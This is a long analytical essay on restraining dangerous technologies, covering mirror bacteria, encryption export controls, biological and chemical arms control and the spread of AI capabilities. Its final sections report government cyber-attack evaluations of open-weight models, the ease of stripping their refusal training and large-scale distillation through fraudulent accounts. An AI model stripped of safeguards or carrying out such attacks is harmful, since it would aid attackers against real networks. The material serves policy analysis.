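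By the time the board considered the papers, the experiments were finished, reviewers had read the manuscripts and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. Intervening is easier before the work begins, when funders decide whether to pay for it. The White House issued a new policy on high-risk research in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, who wrote that the policy treats some research as too risky to pursue. His examples include dangerous "gain-of-function" work, which gives pathogens new abilities. Turning down a project avoids the problem of keeping its results secret, but a private or foreign funder may still pay for it.

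### Mirror life

The campaign against mirror life tries to stop a technology before anyone has it. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost exclusively one form of each. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Chemists have made mirror-image proteins and pieces of mirror-image DNA, but nobody can yet build a whole cell.

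In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, unless new evidence showed them to be safe. Several of the scientists had earlier hoped to make mirror cells. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria would probably have the same difficulty. Most natural food would be the wrong shape for a mirror bacterium, but some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, so it might still grow in people, animals, plants and soil, and nobody could remove it once it had spread. The scientists thought such a cell was probably at least ten years away.

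Support for limits grew during 2025. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss them, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Critics say that the danger is speculative, and that a mirror cell might starve or lose out to natural microbes. They also worry that limits would hinder useful research. Mirror-image molecules break down slowly in the body, which makes them attractive as drugs, and the 38 scientists want work on them to continue. Researchers disagree about whether to restrict the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that builds proteins. It could make drugs more cheaply, but it would also bring a mirror cell much closer.

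Restraint does seem easier at this stage. No company sells mirror bacteria, no army relies on them, and few laboratories have the skills to try making them. H5N1 researchers, by contrast, had finished papers and careers to protect. But early restraint has to rest on predictions, which opponents can reasonably doubt, and warning people about a technology reveals to everyone that it might be dangerous. Mirror life is also an unusually easy case for restraint, because scientists can get most of the expected benefits from mirror-image molecules without building a cell. President Nixon likewise gave up biological weapons when his advisers thought they had little use. Neither example shows that people would give up a technology they expected to make them rich or powerful.

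### How encryption escaped

American controls on encryption software failed in the 1990s because almost none of the conditions for controlling supply applied. The United States had long classed encryption as a munition. Companies could sell strong products at home, but for most of the decade they could generally export only weak ones with 40-bit keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so searching every 128-bit key would take 2⁸⁸ times as long as searching every 40-bit key.

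Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had already released PGP, a free program for strong encryption, in 1991. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Because the export controls did not cover printed books, his supporters published the program's code as a book, took it abroad and scanned it back into computers. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

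Encryption had no scarce ingredient. Its main mathematical methods had been in print since the 1970s, programmers in many countries could turn them into software, and one exported copy was enough to supply the world. Anyone could buy a strong product legally in the United States and send it abroad in seconds. Banks and online shops needed encryption, so American companies that were losing foreign sales lobbied hard against the export rules. Some judges had also begun to treat computer code as protected speech. Controls on DNA suppliers or AI chip makers avoid the worst of these problems because they restrict goods that somebody has to manufacture and ship.

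For years the encryption rules did keep strong encryption out of web browsers sold abroad, which presumably made their traffic easier for American intelligence agencies to read. But a foreign government or criminal who wanted stronger encryption could download PGP, so the rules mostly weakened the security of ordinary users. Some software kept the old export settings long after the law had changed, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using them.

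## How prevention regimes stabilise and destabilise

A weapons ban can go wrong as the encryption rules did, and the consequences may be worse because the ban changes how rival governments judge one another. A government might feel safe enough to forgo the banned weapon, or it might suspect its rival of cheating and decide to act first.

Strategists use "stability" in two main senses. Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) describes an arms race as unstable if a state can gain a significant advantage by building faster than its rival. A crisis is unstable if a state can gain such an advantage by moving first. These are working definitions, and *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* notes that strategists have never agreed on a single meaning. A ban can improve stability in one sense while reducing it in the other.

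### How a ban can calm a rivalry

A government that arms to protect itself can frighten its neighbours into arming as well, which leaves all of them less secure. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how states have tried to escape this security dilemma by limiting offensive weapons. A ban helps partly because generals who want a weapon can no longer argue for it by pointing to a rival that has it. The rival's programme is now a violation to expose, and copying it would be another violation. When Vladimir Pasechnik revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, Britain and the United States pressed Gorbachev to close it and did not restart their own.

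A ban also makes a weapon more expensive, because its owner has to hide it. The Soviet Union needed a civilian drug enterprise as cover for its biological weapons programme, and secrecy kept its own scientists from learning from each other. A hidden weapon is also less useful, because an army can't train with it openly and a government can't use it to deter anyone without admitting that it exists.

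A ban also makes military preparations easier to interpret. If every army could legally hold anthrax bombs, we could infer little about a government's plans from a picture of its troops practising with them. Under a ban, the same picture is cause for alarm, perhaps years before a war. This works only for activities with no peaceful explanation. Fermenters have peaceful uses, so seeing one is ambiguous even when a treaty is in force.

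The effect of shame is harder to measure. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, listed about eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons but never used them. The opponents had none, so fear of nuclear retaliation does not explain the restraint. Schelling treated the taboo on using nuclear weapons as separate from deterrence. That taboo does not cover possession, and several governments openly take pride in their arsenals. The shame attached to biological weapons does extend to possession, and no government now admits to having them.

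### Were the weapons worth having?

Biological weapons have not become standard equipment for armies, as we would expect if these four effects were strong. But a low opinion of the weapons, which helped persuade Nixon to give them up, could also explain this. Britain had already abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s. Both decisions came before the 1972 treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused them.

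*Why you should think of a shovel*, an article on the website of the Indian disarmament campaign CNDP, argues that the Biological Weapons Convention has succeeded because biological weapons are "lousy weapons", so nobody gains much by breaking it. The article also claims that there have been no violations, which is false. The Soviet Union broke the treaty on an enormous scale. South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s while a party to the treaty, and Iraq ran one after signing but before ratifying. The ban did not stop these governments, which evidently thought the weapons were worth a good deal of money and risk.

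The two explanations are partly compatible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values a weapon at 3 and the burden of building it is 2. Without a ban, the government builds it. If a ban raises the burden to 4 through secrecy, shame and the risk of sanctions, it doesn't. A government that values the weapon at 20 builds it either way. A modest penalty can therefore deter many governments that place a low value on the weapon, but only while that value stays low.

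Chemical weapons offer a somewhat better test because their military value is clearer. Iraq used them to help break up Iranian offensives in the 1980s, when international law banned their use in war but not their possession. Since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, every declared stockpile has been destroyed, and Syria's former government is the only actor known to have killed large numbers of people with chemical weapons. The convention was not the only cause, because the end of the Cold War also reduced demand. Still, governments gave up a weapon that had recently worked on the battlefield, which the theory that they give up only useless weapons does not predict.

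### Why cheating matters more near zero

The economist Thomas Schelling thought that arms control should make a surprise attack less rewarding. His *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960) described how thinking about arms control had shifted towards protecting each side's ability to retaliate. By that standard, having fewer weapons is not always safer. In 1962 he wrote an article for *Foreign Affairs* on the role deterrence would play in total disarmament.

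Suppose that two rivals each declare N weapons, and one of them secretly keeps h more:

cheat's stock / rival's stock = (N + h) / N = 1 + h/N

With 50 hidden weapons, the cheat's advantage depends almost entirely on how many both sides have declared.

| Declared by each side | Cheat's real total | Cheat's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,050 | 1 per cent |
| 500 | 550 | 10 per cent |
| 50 | 100 | 100 per cent |
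| 0 | 50 | A monopoly |

Inspectors can miss almost 500 hidden weapons and still keep a cheater's advantage below 10 per cent when each side has 5,000, but they can miss no more than four when each side has 50. Once both sides are supposed to have none, a single hidden weapon gives its owner a monopoly. Verification therefore has to become more accurate as disarmament proceeds, which makes the last step the hardest.

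Schelling's 2009 article is about what would happen after nuclear weapons were abolished, which several former American statesmen were then calling for. He doubted that inspectors could find all the hidden material, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. Disarmament also could not remove the knowledge of how to build a bomb. The United States had needed about five years to make its first two, but a country that had built them before might need only weeks. Schelling compared this to Switzerland, which he wrote did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow. He therefore thought the useful question was how many weapons a government could produce, and how soon.

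If war seemed likely, each former nuclear power would have to assume that the others were rearming. The first to finish could bomb a rival's laboratories, or threaten to do so unless the rival let in inspectors to dismantle them. Schelling expected governments to keep rearmament plans ready and to know exactly which foreign sites they would attack. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) published a similar warning that, in a major war between countries able to build nuclear weapons, each would have a strong incentive to rearm first and stop the other from doing so. Some proposals to threaten rival AI projects with sabotage rely on the same logic.

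Partial disarmament can also create new targets. Schelling worried about plans to make missiles safer by storing their warheads elsewhere. An enemy could then disable a missile by destroying it, its warhead or the road between them. If inspectors have to visit the warhead stores, the stores' locations are no longer secret.

His argument depends on the first few weapons being decisive. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, denied this in a 2009 reply. If a handful of bombs would not give a country dominance, its leaders would have less reason to race for them, and less reason to panic if a rival did. The Center also questioned whether nuclear weapons had kept the peace between the superpowers. Its reply is most convincing for very large countries, which could survive a few strikes and rearm, and less convincing for a small country facing an enemy with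 the only five bombs in the world.

The biological treaty sets the permitted number of weapons at zero, so by this reasoning any hidden stock is a monopoly. The Soviet Union had something close to one for nearly two decades, but it did not gain an overall advantage over the United States, which still had thousands of nuclear weapons. Governments compare whole arsenals, and a monopoly on one weapon matters less to a rival that can retaliate in another way. It would matter more to a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

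Protecting such countries can itself be destabilising. The United States wanted its allies to rely on American nuclear weapons instead of building their own. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, this was harder to achieve if the United States simply accepted that the Soviet Union could destroy it in return. Allies might doubt that an American president would risk New York to defend West Berlin. To reassure them, the United States planned for nuclear strikes that went well beyond answering a Soviet nuclear attack, which made its relationship with the Soviet Union more dangerous.

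### How fast replication rewards the first to start

Schelling was writing about weapons that factories assemble one at a time, whereas Gubrud considered factories that could copy themselves. Gubrud had in mind Drexler's molecular machines, but his argument applies to any stock of weapons or weapon-making equipment that grows exponentially. He wrote that a state would be at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage for each replicator generation it fell behind, and that fear of falling behind would create unprecedented pressure to start first.

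Suppose that two rivals have the same small seed, S, and that each stock doubles every T days. One starts D days before the other. On day t after the first start, with both stocks growing, they have:

leader = S × 2^(t/T)

follower = S × 2^((t − D)/T)

leader / follower = 2^(D/T)

If each side's stock of weapons doubles every five days and the follower starts 30 days late, the leader's stock will be 2⁶, or 64, times as large for as long as both keep growing. With ordinary factories that make the same number of weapons each day, a 30-day head start matters less over time. After a year, the leader would have 365 days of output and the follower 335, an advantage of only 9 per cent.

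The calculation assumes equal seeds, equal doubling times and no shortage of materials. If the follower's stock doubled every four days instead of five, it would catch up on day 150, but by then the leader's stock would have grown about a billionfold, and some resource would almost certainly run out before that happened. Gubrud thought the race would slow when each side had nearly exhausted the matter and energy available to it.

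A limit on growth makes the lead temporary. Suppose neither side can exceed 1,024 times its seed. The leader reaches that limit on day 50, when the follower has 16 times its seed. The follower keeps doubling every five days and catches up on day 80. Both sides know that the leader has only those 30 days to exploit its advantage. Growth limits therefore reduce the reward for winning a long race, but they may increase the temptation to attack during a short one.

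A lead of 64 to 1 matters in practice if the leader can use the extra units to destroy the follower's stock before the follower catches up. Gubrud's machines could perhaps do that. Microbes grow extremely fast, but having more of them does little to disarm an opponent. A state with 64 times as much anthrax as its enemy still could not destroy seed cultures kept in freezers it had never located.

Doubling time matters just as much. Gubrud suggested that mature replicators might copy themselves in 15 minutes, so a one-day head start would allow 96 generations, with raw materials setting the limit on growth. He also thought that factories run entirely by advanced artificial intelligence could in principle build more factories, though much more slowly. If such factories took a year to double in number, a 30-day head start would give a lead of only about 6 per cent.

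Gubrud did not expect any country to get far enough ahead to disarm the others safely, but he thought the fear that one might would be enough to start a race. He proposed that states let their treaty partners monitor their territory for any large build-up. In the five-day example, detecting the leader's build-up after 10 days instead of 30 would cut its lead from 64:1 to 4:1, provided that the follower responded at once. But a follower that responds at once to every warning will sometimes respond to a false one, and its rival may then see a real build-up.

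### Doubts that evidence does not settle

After Nixon renounced biological weapons, the United States destroyed its stocks and gave part of its main germ warfare centre, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to cancer researchers. Ken Alibek, who worked in the Soviet programme, later recalled that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. Their own agency was a cover for weapons work, so the idea must have seemed natural to them.

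American intelligence gave the Soviets further reasons for doubt. During the 1960s the FBI and the US Army used a double agent, Sergeant Joseph Cassidy, to pass military secrets to Moscow. Some of the documents implied that American chemists had perfected a nerve agent that they had abandoned. The Americans hoped that Soviet scientists would waste time on it. The journalist David Wise, who published the story in 2000, suggested that the deception might instead have encouraged the work that led to Novichok agents.

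Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, reported the same year that American agencies had run a similar deception about biological weapons, feeding Moscow false signs of a secret programme. If he was right, those agencies were undermining a renunciation that another part of the American government wanted the Soviet Union to believe. The effect on Soviet decisions is uncertain. The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and had many reasons of its own to continue.

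Inspection also failed to settle whether the United States had ended its biological weapons programme. In December 1991 a Soviet team that included Alibek visited American sites, among them Fort Detrick and a former weapons plant in Arkansas. Alibek concluded that the programme had ended. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report claiming the opposite, because a continuing American threat justified their work. Better evidence can correct an honest mistake, but it does much less when an organisation's budget depends on the threat.

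Defensive research creates suspicion even between governments that are trying to be honest. Scientists need the pathogen to test a vaccine or a detector, and sometimes have to spray it in a sealed chamber. They may also want to build what an enemy might build, to judge what that enemy could do. The Biological Weapons Convention allows protective work, but outsiders see mainly the equipment and the secrecy.

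In September 2001 *The New York Times* described three secret American projects of this kind. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. A Pentagon agency had built a small plant in Nevada with equipment from the open market and used it to grow harmless bacteria, to find out whether others could do the same unnoticed. Another agency planned to recreate a genetically altered anthrax strain that Russian scientists had reported, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it. Officials said all three were defensive, and the bomblet lacked parts it needed to work as a weapon. But the United States had not mentioned the projects in its yearly reports to other parties, and two months earlier it had rejected the inspection protocol.

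American officials would surely have been alarmed to find an unreported copy of a germ bomb in Russia or Iran. But they had a reason to keep their own work secret, since a full account of how to defeat a vaccine would help an attacker. A government can reduce suspicion by reporting that a project exists without publishing its methods, or by inviting foreign scientists to observe, but neither step proves that it has no other projects.

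Russia's accusations about Ukraine show how a rival can exploit this uncertainty. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure former Soviet pathogen collections and to give weapons scientists peaceful work. The programme expanded to Ukraine in 2005, and by 2022 the United States had spent about $200 million on 46 Ukrainian laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites. These facilities kept dangerous microbes because they studied local diseases. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, it described them as part of an American weapons programme. It also claimed that scientists there planned to spread disease with migrating birds.

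Russia used a programme meant to stop the spread of Soviet biological weapons as grounds for accusing America of making such weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no such weapons programme but had neither the mandate nor the means to investigate. Russia published documents about the laboratories, and independent biologists who examined the documents saw ordinary public health work. Russia asked for a Security Council investigation and kept its position when the request failed.

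Accusing a rival of germ warfare is a tactic older than the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. In 1952, China, North Korea and the Soviet Union accused the United States of using it in Korea, and Soviet documents that emerged in 1998 indicate that their side fabricated evidence. But a ban makes such an accusation more serious, because the accused government appears to have broken the law as well as acted cruelly.

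### How enforcement led to war in Iraq

Using force to stop a weapons programme can strengthen it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured Iraqi records, Saddam Hussein decided afterwards to devote more resources to nuclear weapons and to avoid foreign help that might attract attention. By early 1986 Iraqi scientists had separated uranium isotopes. Neither the International Atomic Energy Agency nor American intelligence knew the extent of the work until after the 1991 Gulf War.

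Iraq no longer had stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons when the 2003 war began. UN inspectors returned to the country in November 2002 and made more than 700 inspections in under four months without finding any. The United States, Britain and their allies still invaded on 20 March. The invasion and the fighting that followed killed well over 100,000 people.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains part of the failure from Iraq's side. The government had lied about its past weapons for years. Revealing more would confirm the lies and make an end to sanctions less likely, but continuing to deny everything would also keep the sanctions in place. Saddam's officials also struggled to make their subordinates cooperate. In a later talk on Iraqi records from 2002 and 2003, Braut-Hegghammer said the dilemma had worsened by then, because any new admission of past deception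 would strengthen the case for war.

Another common explanation is that Saddam did not want to look weak. After his capture, he told the FBI that he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran uncertain, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified records. On this view, Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed without revealing to a dangerous neighbour that it was defenceless. Schelling mentioned the same possibility.

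*Sanctions with Inspectors* disputes this explanation and reports no new evidence for it in the Iraqi records. Saddam's recorded conversations suggest he was mostly worried about what the United States would do with a confession. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. He had some grounds for pessimism. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. The next year Congress made overthrowing his government official American policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq would be under sanctions with or without inspectors.

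Saddam Hussein's statement to the FBI has some value as evidence, but he was a prisoner explaining a disastrous decision, and saying he had bluffed Iran made him look better than admitting he had miscalculated. The recordings were made at the time. They don't rule out a concern about Iran, especially in 2002, but they make the broken link between compliance and reward look more important. The Arms Control Association makes a related criticism, that the Security Council demanded permanent disarmament without creating rewards and punishments to match the demand or giving its inspectors the tools they needed.

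Iraq handed over a mass of documents in 1995, after Hussein Kamel defected, and the CIA later judged that Iraq had ended its major concealment efforts then. At the time, however, the disclosure made matters worse, because American analysts took the documents as proof of how well Iraq could hide things. *Misreading Intentions*, a 2006 CIA review obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), faulted analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behaviour from the Iraqi side.

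Once analysts believe that a state is very good at hiding weapons, inspections can hardly change their minds. Suppose that they are 90 per cent sure a state has weapons, and that they think inspectors would miss the weapons nine times out of ten. A search then finds nothing:

chance of weapons = (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1) = 89 per cent

The search has reduced their confidence by one percentage point. If they had thought inspectors would miss the weapons only one time in five, the same empty search would have reduced their confidence to 64 per cent. Because Iraq had earned a reputation for deception in the early 1990s, the inspections of 2002 and 2003 did almost nothing to reassure people who held this view.

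Even a less certain government might have attacked. Game Theory 101's *The Iraq War* describes how a state that can't tell whether its rival is building nuclear weapons may sometimes rationally attack one that isn't. If a war does 20 units of harm and letting a hostile state arm does 100, war looks worthwhile whenever the chance of a programme exceeds 20 per cent. A government that fought at 25 per cent would be attacking a state with no programme three times out of four. The calculation leaves out the option of waiting for inspectors to learn more, which was available in March 2003, and it depends on accurately estimating the harm the war will do.

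Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States invaded Iraq mainly to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, which American leaders thought would quickly shift the balance of power. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into a security school, which emphasises weapons and terrorism, and a hegemony school, which thinks the purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, the ban on Iraq's weapons was more a justification for the war than a cause of it. That would still be a danger of prevention regimes, because a government that wants a war for other reasons can present it as enforcement.

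### Research that moves off the list

A rule that names particular weapons gives engineers a reason to work on others. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and navies then competed to build cruisers just small enough to escape those limits. The Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany's heavy artillery but did not cover long-range rockets, which the German army began to develop around 1930. A more recent case is Novichok agents, which the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists did not cover until 2020.

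The general purpose criterion also makes weapons based on unlisted chemicals illegal, but inspectors are less likely to notice them. Adding an agent to a list can also draw attention to it. Officials have to describe a chemical precisely enough for companies to recognise it, and anyone else can learn from the description which family of molecules is worth studying.

Exceptions also steer research. The chemical convention's exception for law enforcement left room for work on drugs that knock people out. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 hostages. The drugs killed over 120 of the hostages. The parties to the convention decided only in December 2021, by a vote that Russia opposed, that police may not use such aerosols.

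Anyone who evades a control list by developing a new agent lacks the decades of published experience available for known ones. They must test how toxic it is, how long it keeps and how to spread it, which takes skilled staff and time and leaves traces. Lists therefore work better against small groups, which usually copy a known recipe, as Aum Shinrikyo did with sarin, than against governments that can fund their own research.

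### What tips the balance

A prevention regime's stabilising effects depend most on how much a government wants the weapon. Shame and expense will deter governments much less if the weapon becomes cheap, reliable and hard to trace, because its benefit then rises while the penalties stay the same.

The danger of breakout depends on whether a head start would be decisive before others could react. That is much less likely if rivals can retaliate by other means, as the United States could throughout the Soviet violation, or if the weapon multiplies slowly. Where neither condition holds, a ban that removes every existing weapon could leave the parties more afraid of one another than before, unless they could detect a build-up within a doubling or two.

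A ban is also less stable when a state thinks it protects an enemy's superiority, because that state has less reason to comply and its enemy has more reason to suspect it of cheating. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that states often negotiate limits to keep an advantage. The United States and Britain held Japan to six-tenths of their naval strength in the 1920s, and Japan left the system in 1936. Egypt has refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention while Israel stays outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

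Enforcement is safest when the accused government can expect to benefit from telling the truth. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical programmes in December 2003, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions the following year. The deal looked like a model until 2011, when NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's government said at the time that Libya had been foolish to disarm. The next government that has to choose between confessing and hiding will remember both the sanctions relief and the overthrow.

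Gubrud thought monitoring would be much easier to set up while nations were at peace than in the middle of an arms race. He also expected that in a serious crisis, even the threat of violence would probably drive states out of a weak regime. Inspectors would then lose access just when rivals most needed to know that nobody was rearming.

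## How fast dangerous AI capabilities spread

A government that wants to limit who has a dangerous AI capability needs to know how soon others will get it. The capability can spread in five ways. A developer may publish a model's weights, or a thief may steal them. A rival may work out the same methods independently, or may train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. The cost of any given level of ability also keeps falling, so people who could not afford it last year may be able to afford it now. A measure that slows one route may not affect the others. For example, better security on a developer's servers doesn't stop a rival from asking the model millions of questions and training on the answers.

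### The lag of open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access. Downloading takes only hours, so how fast dangerous capabilities spread through open-weight models depends on how long those models take to match the best closed ones.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models lagged the world's best models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day in the period, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many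 times from random samples of the data and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. That rule favours open-weight models, and when they required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer count, using a different index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

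An open-weight model can have a short lag at release even if earlier capabilities took much longer to spread. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and that Llama was the first to do so. Llama arrived late but surpassed GPT-4, reaching the level of a newer model. Defenders care most about the time from a capability's first appearance to its open release, which nobody can measure until the release.

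Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It used METR's data on how long a task models can complete in half of their attempts, measured by the hours the task takes a human. Mozilla also estimated that this task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. A lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems doubtful, because Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag has grown slightly, from three months over 2023 to 2025 to four months in 2026.

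### Why equal scores can mislead

General tests may be a poor measure of how much harm a model could do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a separate measurement of hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models and estimated that they lagged by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

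The shorter figure comes from 70 separate exercises in skills such as finding flaws in programs. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The longer figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best at hacking even when it was released, so on that test DeepSeek's model was further behind than AISI's headline range suggests. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

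Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in late July 2026, shows how far a model's general and dangerous abilities can diverge. Raschka puts it 95 days behind on general ability. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested its hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the leading American models turned an average of 20 out of 41 known flaws in Chrome's software into full control of the target, while Kimi K3 managed none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the attack in one attempt out of ten.

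The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a rival that trained on answers from Claude, Anthropic's model, would have collected few examples of that skill. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Developers of open-weight models may instead work harder to raise their scores on public benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't prepare for in the same way. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

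But benchmarks may also understate the danger from open-weight models. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards before testing them, which an ordinary customer cannot do. A weaker model that complies with an attacker's requests is more useful to him than a closed model that refuses them, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent offensive work in the tests. Users can also improve an open-weight model after its release by training it further or giving it better tools. AISI made no special effort to do this and thinks its results slightly underestimate what the open-weight models could do.

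Cheaper models also let an attacker make more attempts for the same money. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one attempt with Opus cost as much as about 71 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts help if success is partly a matter of luck, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

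### Safeguards after publication

A company that runs a closed model can monitor how customers use it, block dangerous requests, ban accounts and fix weaknesses as it finds them. It loses these options when it publishes the weights. The only remaining safeguards are in the model itself, mainly training to refuse harmful requests, and AISI says that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. AISI's testers met few refusals. CAISI concluded in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that users who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are.

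Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data seems to last longer than other safeguards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering texts on dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the missing subject, far more than models with other safeguards could withstand. However, they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and someone with enough text and computing power could presumably train the missing knowledge back in. Filtering is probably less suited to preventing help with hacking, which relies on many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

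Persuading developers not to publish the most dangerous weights is the more reliable way to slow spread by this route. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) argue that verification modelled on nuclear safeguards is no longer sufficient, because people can run capable models on local hardware where nobody can monitor their use. They suggest taxing AI products according to how much the products could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, which would reward developers for restricting access. Such a tax would need wide support to work, because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. An American or European tax would reach their developers only through trade, and people can download the weights for free.

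### Rediscovery and distillation

A company can also reach a capability through its own research, even if the first developer keeps its methods secret. Knowing that the capability is possible helps, as it would help a later team rebuild nuclear weapons. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing the details of its training. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, the first very capable open-weight reasoning model, though R1 did not quite catch up with OpenAI.

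Rediscovery can be faster still between companies of similar strength. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two models appeared so close together that neither company is likely to have copied the other's finished model, so secrecy would not have preserved much of a lead. The need for computing power and experienced staff, which few companies have on this scale, slows rediscovery more than secrecy does.

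Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer rediscovered a capability or distilled it from another model by training on that model's outputs. American agencies allege that DeepSeek trained R1 on the outputs of American models. Distillation is a normal technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service, gaining some of its abilities without doing all the research behind them.

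In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a cap on each account's use would have had to be quite tight to stop them. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee in a letter that Chinese companies had moved from copying its models' written reasoning to more elaborate methods, such as generating new training data and cleaning it on a large scale. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter and adds that American developers have themselves been accused of training on other people's data without permission.

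The US government took up the complaint on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy, saying that it significantly shortened development and reduced its cost. China has rejected the claims.

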